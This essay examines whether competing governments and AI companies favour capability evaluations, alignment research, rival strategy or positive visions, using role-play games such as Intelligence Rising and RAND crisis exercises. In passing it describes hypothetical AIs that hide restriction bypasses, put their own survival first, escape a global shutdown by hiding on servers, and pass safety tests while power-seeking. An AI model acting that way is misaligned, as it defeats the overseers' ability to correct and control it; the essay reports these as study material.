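# Which AI safety research governments and companies prioritise when they compete

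## Safety research agendas and how to measure their priority

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence systems do or might do. It divides into agendas, each with its own questions and methods. Some researchers test whether a model could help an attacker write malware, others try to train models to do what their users want, and others study what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. Universities and charities fund part of this work. Much of the rest depends on governments and frontier companies, the few firms that develop the most capable models.

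Many of these governments and companies think they are in a race, where reaching advanced AI before a rival matters greatly. People who follow the field often say that racing actors favour tests of what models can do and strategy against rivals, neglect research on making models pursue intended goals, and hardly think about what a good future with highly capable AI would be. Some support for this view comes from *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which reports on 43 sessions of a simulated race. Teams playing companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. However, players also rarely gave priority to audits of the companies, which fits the view badly because audits are a form of evaluation, like the tests that racing actors are said to favour.

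The claim combines several statements, and each could be true while the others are false. It may be true of governments but not of companies, which have models to train and products to sell. An institute may prioritise evaluations far above alignment research without working on geopolitics. A company may spend heavily on alignment research and nothing on describing a good future.

Companies compete with each other, and so do states. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing to sell shares as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless AI comes to improve AI, and as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes a US president who resists regulation because it might let China overtake, and a Chinese government that accuses Washington of seeking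 a monopoly. American companies chase the most capable models, while China seeks wide adoption of cheap, open ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this difference to industry constraints as well as Beijing's policy. Safety may also become part of the competition. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry finds it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

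### The agendas

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can do dangerous things. In an uplift study, for instance, researchers might give one group of novices a model and another group only a search engine, set both the same laboratory-planning task, and compare their results. The difference estimates how much the model helped. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists uplift studies among the priorities for biological and chemical security.

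An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. Testers might set a model a task that it cannot finish within its permissions, then watch whether it stops and reports the problem or bypasses the restriction and hides that it did. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities, which are tendencies in behaviour. A model may know how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon and still not do it. *VirtualCrime* (2026), a study of language models acting as criminals in a simulated environment, found that two Anthropic models executed each turn nearly equally well but differed widely in what the study calls over-harm propensity. A buyer comparing only their capability scores would have missed that difference.

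Alignment research looks for ways to make models pursue the intended goals and to know that they do. A common training method has people compare pairs of answers and adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. This method becomes less reliable when the answers are too difficult for people to judge. Alignment research therefore includes projects that train a second model to point out errors to the human judges, then measure whether their judgements improve.

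Interpretability explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. For example, a researcher might look for a pattern of internal activity that appears when a model gives a false answer to a question it can answer correctly. The methods can serve purposes other than alignment, though most people would class this as alignment research. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, considers the use of these methods to detect deception and identify dangerous capabilities, and whether other methods work just as well.

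A positive vision is a description of a good future with highly capable AI, specific enough to guide choices. The hope that AI will benefit all of humanity does not qualify, because it is compatible with almost any decision. *AI 2040*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors, comes closer. As the host of a Lawfare podcast described it, the United States and China make their AI research highly transparent to prevent a race, which is a policy a minister could adopt or reject. The scenario is only a partial example, because it is mainly about how to delay superintelligence.

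### One staff list, two answers

Alignment evaluations could be classed with capability evaluations, because they are tests, or with alignment research, because they measure whether a model is aligned. Existing classifications do not resolve this. The Singapore Consensus places tests for models that conceal misalignment under risk assessment, in the same subsection as tests of cyber capability. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) sorts conference papers by topic and groups scheming and deception with dangerous-capability evaluations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which also maps the literature, places 203 entries on the "science of evaluations" under forecasting and metascience, even though it has a separate heading for monitoring, detection and evaluation.

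Whether deception testing is classified as evaluation or alignment can greatly change how much priority each appears to get. Suppose an institute has 100 research staff, of whom 60 test dangerous capabilities, 20 test models for deception and 20 improve training methods. If the deception testers count as evaluators, evaluation has four times as many staff as alignment (80 to 20). If they count as alignment staff, the ratio falls to three to two (60 to 40).

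The choice of classification also affects trends. Suppose ten of the capability testers move to deception testing the following year. Alignment's share stays at 20% under the first classification but rises from 40% to 50% under the second. A critic and a defender of the institute could both quote correct figures and still disagree about whether anything had improved. Reporting the three groups separately avoids this disagreement, if the institute publishes enough detail.

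### Five measures of priority

Money is the most obvious measure, because an organisation that spends it on one agenda cannot spend it on another. But spending figures are often less reliable than they look. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which tracks charitable grant-makers, saw the total on one grant-maker's website rise from $89 million to $266 million between year-end and June, and doubled that increase to estimate the full-year figure. Budgets also change slowly. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, found that money and research attention rarely align and that one tends to trail the other by years. A small budget may therefore reflect what funders thought some time ago.

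Staff and computing power are closer to the work itself. Computing power matters because experiments on large models compete for the same chips as the training of new models and the service to customers. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, as Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, recalls. Twenty percent of a fixed stock becomes a smaller share of a growing one. The reverse also happens: in Gan's model, total computing power doubles every six months, so a safety programme with a constant 5% share doubles just as fast. (The 5% is an assumption of the model and no measurement of any company.)

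Outsiders can seldom see how a company divides its computing power between safety research and work on stronger models. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, which show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure does not separate the two kinds of research. Even inspectors with full access would struggle to separate them, since much research serves both purposes. For that reason, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggests a legal minimum of perhaps 25% of computing power for safety, would require companies to publish the code and results of that work, with limited exceptions. A company that used the reserved chips to build better products would then share the benefit with its competitors. Headcounts are also flawed, because they count a senior scientist and a new assistant the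 same. An agenda that needs few people and almost no chips, such as positive visions, will look small on either measure, however seriously its sponsors take it.

Publication counts show almost the opposite of this claim. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 they counted as safety research, 761 dealt mainly with interpretability and 398 with alignment training. Only 11 dealt with dangerous-capability evaluations and six with strategy and forecasting. The count covers only papers accepted at academic conferences. Companies put many of their capability tests in the reports that accompany new models, and governments keep much of their thinking about rivals secret. The count also includes much university work, which reveals little about what a ministry or a frontier company would fund.

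Official texts allow comparisons between countries and years for which no usable budgets are published, but governments and companies can state priorities without acting on them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine companies, calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for practice, citing a gap between reassuring messages and commercial conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. The grades are judgements from that standpoint. Some texts also record what their signatories think should come first rather than what they fund. The Singapore Consensus, for example, is explicitly a scientific statement and not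 a policy document.

The last measure is the power to stop a release. An agenda has weight if its findings can keep a profitable model off the market, however few people work on it. Most frontier companies publish a frontier safety framework, a set of rules on which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. According to Silva and Oduro, these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and loss of control. Tests for these risks therefore have a route to a release decision, which a paper on training methods lacks. The rules still leave open who decides. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. This measure misses research with no bearing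 on the next release. It also misses informal influence, such as when a researcher persuades colleagues to fix a model months before any formal review.

### What simulations can show

Simulations let designers choose the circumstances people respond to, while budgets, papers and rules record what happened under one set of circumstances. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario and participants in assigned roles decide how to act. Laboratory games are similar, but they have simpler rules and pay participants. Both can show which choices people make under stated incentives. Designers can also estimate how a close rival changes those choices by randomly assigning players to versions of the same game with and without one, which is hard to do with real governments.

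The games cannot show how often real actors make those choices. If players neglected alignment research in nine games out of ten, it would not follow that nine in ten companies will do so. Players have little at stake, and few of them hold the positions they play. The rules may also produce part of the result, so choices that the rules leave open are better evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, for example, designed their game so that companies race ahead unless governments regulate or plan early, which partly explains why governments fall behind in it.

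### Low attention and lowered attention

Even if every measure showed little effort going into alignment research, that would not be enough to show that competition was the cause. Researchers would need a standard for calling the level of effort low. Gan cites one from 2024, when the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. They would also need a comparison to show that competition lowered the level, such as between the same organisation before and after a rival caught up, or between organisations under strong and weak competitive pressure.

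The conference papers show how the two statements differ. In Silva and Oduro's count, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. That may still be far too low if the subject is urgent, but it is more than twelve times the 2020 share, and the increase came while companies were competing hard. Without that competition, the share might have grown faster or stayed near zero. It is similarly hard to tell how much competition caused the tilt towards capability tests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that evaluation of modern AI systems has mostly measured capabilities, and if this is a habit across the field, racing cannot be the whole cause.

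Shares and amounts can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the invented institute, in its original form, receives a larger budget because its government fears a rival. It doubles both testing groups, to 120 and 40 staff, and raises the training group from 20 to 30. Competition has then increased the amount of work on training methods by half but lowered its relative priority, since its share of staff has dropped from 20% to about 16%.

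Economic theory gives no single prediction. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which firms may prefer a slower, safer race but find it difficult to slow down alone. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that rivalry can produce premature deployment, but also delay when each firm waits to learn from the others' experiments. *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. These arguments concern speed or the total effort on safety. If a firm cut every agenda by the same proportion, the models of hasty deployment would be right, but the claim about evaluations and alignment research would be wrong.

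Company rules give more direct evidence of competition. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, and that some cited conditions tied to competitors. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines the related practice of judging a model's risk against that of a model a competitor has released. Because such rules mention competitors explicitly, the link to competition does not have to be inferred from timing. A company may still cite its rivals as a convenient justification, and a weaker pledge to pause is not evidence of whether the money went to capability tests or to alignment research.

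## Intelligence Rising and other role-played races

A weakened pledge doesn't show what a company's researchers worked on instead. Some role-played races make this easier to see, because each team has to assign its researchers to projects every turn. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, the game played in the 43 sessions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied. Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), conceived it after a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017, and a wider group gave it fixed rules from 2019 onwards. It is mainly a teaching tool. *Intelligence Rising*, CSER's description of the game, lists making advanced AI and its risks feel more plausible as the game's first purpose, especially for policy teams and students.

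### How the game works

Four teams, usually of two or three players each, represent the governments of the United States and China, an American company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one, Tencent or Baidu. A round covers two years of game time and takes about half an hour, so a four-hour session covers a decade or so. The teams negotiate, then each commits to two actions without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator works out the results and narrates them.

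An action can be almost anything the players think of, from a new law to a hacking operation. Teams draw on hard power (armed force), soft power (influence), cyber power and a budget. A team may keep its research and one of its two actions each round secret. A government that uses both actions on tariffs and a cyberattack has none left that round for safety policy.

Each team assigns all its "AI talent", an abstract stock that covers researchers, data and computing power, to research projects on a technology tree. The tree has four levels and two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Teams must finish earlier technologies before starting later ones. The fourth level contains what the designers call radically transformative AI, either as a single agent that pursues goals or as a comprehensive set of AI services. The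 tree also contains safety technologies, which teams must research separately.

Much of the other research benefits a team immediately. Intelligence Rising's introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, show some of the cards. A general language model adds one unit of talent, a text-continuation product one unit of budget, and automated propaganda one unit of soft power. New products can also cause harms, which the game calls "concerns". If no team deals with them, they lower a shared score for global stability. The score starts at seven out of ten, and in an example from the study it has fallen to two or three by the fourth turn.

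Dice rolls determine whether research succeeds. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a version in which a team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project. According to the slides, a five or a six is a success. If one success is enough to finish a project, a team that puts six units on a single capability project succeeds about 91% of the time. If it moves three of them to a safety technology, each project has about a 70% chance. Safety research therefore slows a team down in the round in which it is done, while its main reward comes at the end of the game.

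A team wins if one of its four resources stays three points above the next highest for a full round, or if it safely develops transformative AI. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero or if anyone develops transformative AI with insufficient safety measures. A final dice roll determines whether the AI is safe. Earlier safety research improves the odds by an amount that is partly up to the facilitator, and the facilitators in the study handled this slightly differently. Several teams often reach transformative AI on the last turn, in which case each rolls separately and everyone loses if any result is unsafe. If three teams each had an 80% chance of a safe system (an invented figure), all three systems would be safe only about half the time.

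### A company's choices from start to finish

Arranging the study's recurring patterns in order gives a typical game for a team playing Alphabet. In the first rounds, the team uses its actions to recruit talent, for example by opening research centres in Europe and Africa, and puts that talent into technologies that will attract more. In the negotiations, it tells both governments how important AI safety is. Companies give this message some substance by doing safety research, sometimes jointly with rivals or in a new organisation shared with a government.

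Later, when a rival comes close, Alphabet puts most of its talent into the basic research that unlocks the next level, openly or in secret, and postpones the safety technologies. Alternatively, it tries to persuade governments to pay for them, or all the companies to pay at the same time. The facilitators call the gap between companies' words and conduct hypocritical, but the companies also face a real problem, because everyone benefits from safety research while only those who pay for it bear the cost. Once the fourth level is within reach, Alphabet quickly moves its talent to the missing safety technologies and urges the others to do the same.

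In almost all games, the facilitators ask the team that is about to deploy whether it wants to wait. They report that no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Many of the players already knew about those concerns before the game.

In one player's anecdote from an online game, early safety research became a reason to race. The player, who controlled Alphabet, recalled that under pressure from China and the United States the company turned to safety research and advertised itself as responsible, partly to attract talent. It joined an agreement to stop most capability research, but companies that no player controlled carried on, and Alphabet's player began to fear that one of them would reach transformative AI first. Alphabet had the most talent and had done the most safety research, so the player decided that if anyone was going to build transformative AI, it should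 be Alphabet. The company broke the agreement, and China attacked its headquarters.

In the same game, China did choose to delay full deployment of its own system for years of safety checks, but only after an exchange of attacks had left the United States close to collapse. Players may be much more willing to wait when no rival can deploy first.

### What the facilitators reported

The study draws on the experience of three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who ran the 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. For 17 of the games, facilitators filled in an optional form afterwards, describing the main events and ranking eleven themes such as espionage and agreements between states. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any games, gave each of the three a reminder prepared from their own forms. Each then separately listed answers to three questions,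 including one about recurring storylines, strategies and behaviours, and the three grouped their answers in a session that Saeri led.

This structured elicitation makes it harder for one person's opinion to dominate, but it cannot recover details that nobody wrote down. Most of the findings are expressed in words such as "often" or "rarely", without a count. The three facilitators had also been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

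In the study, "AI safety" means work on alignment, so the finding that companies put safety off directly supports, within the game, the claim that racing companies neglect alignment research.

The government teams, by contrast, mostly used their actions to gain a national advantage or to deal with harms from products that companies had already released. Some were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or approaching transformative AI. The American team also faced elections every second turn. In some games a government took strong safety measures early and then moved to other goals. The facilitators suspect that real governments could become complacent in the same way and might return to safety only after an accident.

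However, the facilitators thought that companies behaved less responsibly than either government, and that players running China tended to prioritise aligned systems, for instance by having Tencent put talent into safety research. As a result, when China won, the players had often reduced the risks from unsafe AI as far as they could. This is poor evidence of how the Chinese government would behave, since most players came from Europe and the United States and were more comfortable in Western roles. But it does show that a team could put alignment first and still compete under these rules.

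In almost every game, at least one actor also championed AI safety, sometimes starting halfway through. The facilitators could not tell whether the player believed in the cause or was cynically seeking soft power. Gruetzemacher said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) that safety sometimes still gets priority in a race if it counts as part of national security, broadly defined. If so, concern about rivals need not always draw attention away from alignment research.

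### Few audits and much espionage

The games give little support to the idea that racing actors favour evaluations. Deception was common. In one of the study's examples, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance capabilities until all the safety research is complete, then secretly advances them. The facilitators cite this kind of behaviour as a reason for rigorous audits, in which outsiders inspect what a company is doing. Yet players rarely gave audit policies priority, and instead made broad use of cyber power to spy on each other.

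The format may explain some of this. Government players often struggled to think of inventive regulation, and neither the slides nor the study describes a ready-made project for testing dangerous capabilities. A team that wanted such tests would have had to invent them and give up another action. The sessions also began three years before the first national AI safety institutes opened, when fewer players would have had an example to copy. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research on governing advanced AI, but the study leaves out all the games that used it. Players might have chosen audits more often if they had been given a list of policies.

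Audits are also broader than capability evaluations, because an inspector can check whether a company keeps a promise without testing what its model can do. The finding therefore counts against the claim without refuting it. But if racing made people eager to test AI systems, players who all suspected each other should have shown that eagerness, and they hardly did. They were very interested in what their rivals were doing and used spies to find out. That supports the part of the claim about strategy against rivals much better than the part about evaluations.

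### How much the rules explain

The designers built a race into the game and made technical progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would leave thinking it might come sooner than they had assumed. The rules also partly explain why teams delay investing in safety. Talent invested in products and capabilities can bring in more talent, while safety technologies count mainly at the final roll, so even a team that cares a great deal about survival has a reason to invest in them late.

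Real alignment research may not work like this. If Rinehart is right that the pressure to release new models gives companies an incentive to build better alignment tools, some of the work benefits them long before any final test, and they will do more of it than the game suggests. Other work may take too many years to be rushed at the end. The facilitators came to believe that coordination on safety research cannot wait until the last moment.

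It is harder to blame the rules for the players' refusal to delay deployment, since everyone loses if the system is unsafe and the facilitators openly offered the delay. Still, the players risked only losing a game, and perhaps they wanted to see the result of the dice roll. Earlier evidence also suggests that the rules were not the only cause. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox reported in 2020 that in almost all games players pursued ever more advanced technologies with all the resources they could spare, even when earlier advances had proved risky or destabilising. The game had no formal victory conditions then, so they cannot have caused this. But the designers had already made talent scarce to create competition, and they had played only a small number of games with the new system.

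The facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study with Saeri. They acknowledge that they may have steered the stories, knowingly and unknowingly. The players were a narrow group. Groups found the game by word of mouth, and five sessions took place at conferences for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Twenty-one sessions were in Britain and seven in the United States, and none of the listed locations was in China. In at least 25 games, most of the players worked in AI development or AI governance or were training to do so.

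This clustering could distort the results in either direction. People who worry about AI should be more willing than the average executive to devote resources to safety, so it is striking that even they put it off. On the other hand, they had probably read a good deal about reckless AI companies, and may have acted out what they had read when asked to play one. Two or three friends with a sheet of instructions are also unlike a company with a board, investors and thousands of staff. RAND's exercises with officials and experts use somewhat more realistic players, at least on the government side.

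Every session also had rivals, so without a comparison the study can't show that competition caused the results. Payoff models of races can vary the number of rivals or the distance between them, but they leave out the open-ended choices that make the role-play interesting.

### No points for a good future

In 2020 Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox hoped that role-play would promote shared visions for beneficial AI. Their early free-form games produced descriptions of the future. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a population mostly content because of a universal basic income, and China preparing to send 10,000 people to Mars. This was the facilitator's account of where the players' choices had led, and nobody had used it to guide those choices.

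The later rules gave players no reason to write a positive vision. A team can win through a lead in cyber power or a safe roll of the dice, whatever it plans to do afterwards. A player who represented the United States in the online game described above complained that one party could win or everyone could lose, but the players could not all win together. This player had favoured cooperation early on because it seemed appealing, though the rules gave no incentive to cooperate, and later chose to ignore it when Alphabet broke the agreement. The absence of positive visions from the results is therefore almost worthless as evidence about real governments and companies.

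The question of what a good future would be still came up indirectly. In the same online game, the American team put all its talent into a technology named after coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But Alphabet had asked for the research because it would strengthen safety. In many games, the last round depended on whose values a transformative AI would spread. States that were behind sometimes attacked because they expected the winner to impose its own system on everyone. The facilitators concluded that a good outcome often requires an agreement that lets both democratic and non-democratic governments survive. Such an agreement is at least part of a positive vision, and it also served a purpose within the race, since a rival with a guaranteed place in the future has less reason to start a war. Players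 seldom reached one because they usually left the negotiations until the last minutes.

### The AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project runs a tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*, its scenario of very fast AI progress. The game begins much later in the race than Intelligence Rising does, in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that writes code better than any human and China has stolen a copy. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run the exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 people in each session of about four hours. Past participants include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Most runs end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen every time, some runs include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in world war.

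The project has described this range of endings but has not published counts of what players chose, so most of the detail comes from participants' anecdotes. People are more likely to write about a dramatic session than a dull one, and confidentiality rules at some sessions prevent players from saying who did what.

Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a session in which about a dozen people played roles such as the US president and the president's chief of staff. One man represented the whole AI safety community. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its starting values. The result was a system that was not evil but would put its own survival above what was right for humanity. This rule affects any conclusion about priorities, because dice settle whether the first powerful system is aligned and no player can influence that result by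 funding alignment research earlier. With so little game time left, emergency measures are bound to attract more attention than long research programmes.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a piece in the newsletter The Real AI, recounts such measures in a Washington session with well-known AI thinkers and former officials. The AI openly turned against its operators, and the players had every server in the world unplugged. They still lost, because the shutdown took months and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. These players did not put the race before safety, at least once the danger was obvious.

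In some runs the organisers script one government to take the risk seriously from the start. A participant in two of these runs reported opposite results. In the first, the American president's team was much more worried and more competent than the participant expects a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. The script resembled the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, where the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the second run, China's government was the worried and competent one, the others behaved as the players thought they really would, and the AIs won easily.

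The participant attributed the difference to leverage. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, so China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China had little to offer a leading country that did not want to stop, and it failed to win over even economic partners such as Brazil. It was ahead of the United States on safety but put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thought China could have played more boldly. Because the script supplied the concern, the runs cannot show how often governments will feel it. They suggest, from one game each, that a government's concern may not be enough if its rival is ahead and does not share it.

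Audits were missing from Intelligence Rising, but in the run with a worried China the American companies did test their AI for safety and still missed the problem. The AI was power-seeking but observed some ethical limits, and the companies tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which it would have avoided anyway.

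## RAND's crisis exercises with officials and experts

RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, runs crisis exercises whose players include serving officials and former deputy secretaries. In its national security scenarios, everyone plays a member of a government. The exercises therefore provide some evidence about what governments want, but almost none about what companies do with their researchers.

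Before the current interest in AI, RAND used the method, known as "The Day After", to study nuclear proliferation. Its researchers later took senior officials and industry representatives through an imagined attack on information systems, as described in RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. The present series, Infinite Potential, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Experts disagree about the definition, which affected some of the results. In an early account of the series, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour session. The number of simulations is now in the hundreds, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*.

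### Two hours and two turns

Each exercise has 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. In the standard version they play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. An expert briefs the group on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The participants ask questions, go through options that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend what the president should do. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process.

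A notetaker records the judgements that decisions depended on, the capabilities participants wished they had, and the prepared plans ("playbooks") they wanted. RAND's analysts then look for common points across several runs of the same scenario. The notes include needs that participants implied but did not state, so some entries are an analyst's interpretation.

The resulting lists are a weak measure of priority. In Intelligence Rising, a team that put talent into safety had less for everything else, whereas a participant in a RAND exercise can ask for ten capabilities without having to choose between them. The lists show what participants thought of, but participants may not have been willing to give up much to get it.

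RAND deliberately built its exercises around crises. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the effects of AGI are so large and uncertain that the US government probably won't deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through incidents that demand a response. If they are right, what officials ask for in an emergency is a fair guide to what governments will later fund, though it is a poor one if governments set their research budgets in calmer years.

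### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of the scenario closest to a race. The scenario opens with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it says represents AGI.

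Both turns depend on a technical claim that participants could not check. China's programme is much more alarming if 12 months is a realistic timetable, and a company that wants public support has a reason to call its system AGI. Participants wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad well enough to judge such claims. They also wanted it to be able to work out quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage.

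Participants in this scenario were asking for capability evaluation, but for an unusual purpose. Testers normally look for dangerous abilities so that a company can fix a model or hold it back. These participants needed to know how far each side's AI had advanced so they could decide how to respond to China. A government could become very good at this kind of assessment and still know little about whether a model is safe to use.

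Participants also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they identified ways to give the companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. All of these measures would speed up AI development.

However, the groups did not agree on whether to speed up. Participants who thought falling behind China mattered more than threats to humanity recommended countering China's progress or accelerating America's. Those who stressed safety risks recommended seeking an entente with China, even if that meant giving up some of the American advantage. People who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual procedures.

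Participants facing the same rival and the same news made opposite recommendations, depending on how they weighed the dangers. RAND did not assign these opinions at random, so they may not have caused the recommendations. Someone who already distrusts China, for example, might play down AI risk because the remedies require cooperation. The split also shows how broad "strategy towards rivals" is. It includes both seeking an agreement with Beijing and trying to slow Beijing down, although only the second is a form of racing.

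Predd and colleagues report that the participants who favoured an entente wanted it for the sake of longer-term human security. This aim is too general to count as a positive vision.

### Robot Insurgency

Alignment research aims partly to prevent people from losing control of AI systems, so a scenario about uncontrolled AI should bring it to mind more readily than most. RAND ran one such exercise, Robot Insurgency, four times over two months from spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government learns that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and begun to take over factories, and they do not communicate.

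The four runs had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The mix varied widely. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior, while the fourth had only officials. Smith and colleagues do not compare the groups, but they usually say whether a point came up in all four runs or only in some. Points that came up in all four were therefore raised both in a group of officials and in a group made up mostly of junior analysts playing officials.

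In every run, participants wanted above all to know who had attacked. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they needed China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while working closely with it against the AI, so a wrong guess could have been disastrous. Participants in every run suggested investing in ways to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly.

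Participants also wanted a way to examine AI models quickly, perhaps by capturing a copy of the rogue agent. Some thought the government should be able to do this itself, and others suggested a partnership with AI companies, which employ most of the people with the necessary skills. They also asked for a way to shut down selected machines without shutting down everything, backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing. In the second turn, every group looked for ways to attack the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

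Alignment research is not among the seven key issues, seven main capabilities and five playbooks that Smith and colleagues list, though three entries are related to it. Participants wanted to understand the rogue agent's motives and psychology, which interpretability researchers might help with, but their purpose was to communicate with an AI that had already escaped. Rapid model analysis might use some of the same techniques, but it would also happen after the event. In all four runs, at least some participants wanted to develop AI quickly for cyberdefence, which would mean building more AI during the emergency without necessarily making it more reliable.

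The report doesn't describe a desirable long-run outcome either. Participants discussed how to contain the agents, restore services and prevent panic. They came closest to discussing how people should live alongside such systems when they asked for rules of engagement with an autonomous being that lives mainly in cyberspace.

### A pandemic and a misused national model

RAND's other security scenarios concern misuse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

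The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would help against any new disease, whether or not AI had played a part in it. They also proposed monitoring more closely who was acquiring the weapons, and doing more intelligence and counterintelligence work.

Capability evaluations could have informed the participants' main disagreements. They debated whether AI merely amplifies existing biological threats or changes them completely, which is roughly what uplift studies are designed to measure. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. If a model adds little to what an attacker can already do, restricting it hinders science and commerce with little gain in security. Even so, participants first asked for a way to detect outbreaks, which fits poorly with the idea that governments favour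 model testing above everything else.

Independent testing was more prominent in Europe. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset.

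The officials had no reliable way to assess the model's risks themselves. They depended on what the developer chose to tell them, and the developer had reason to play the risks down. They concluded that governments need independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks, and that public funding and procurement could give them leverage to get more information from developers. In the second turn, another company's model appeared with the same abilities, few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. Independent testers could have measured how dangerous it was, but the government no longer had a developer it could pressure. The officials' other priorities, such as reviews of national cyberdefences and agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, would still have helped.

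Of RAND's exercises, the European sessions most clearly support the view that governments favour evaluations. They are weaker evidence that governments do so because they are racing. The attackers were criminals, not a rival state, and the officials wanted tests because they could not trust a domestic company. The scenario also made tests an obvious request, and RAND developed the exercises with Mila, a Canadian AI institute, and the UK AI Security Institute, which itself tests models.

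### Business and civil society

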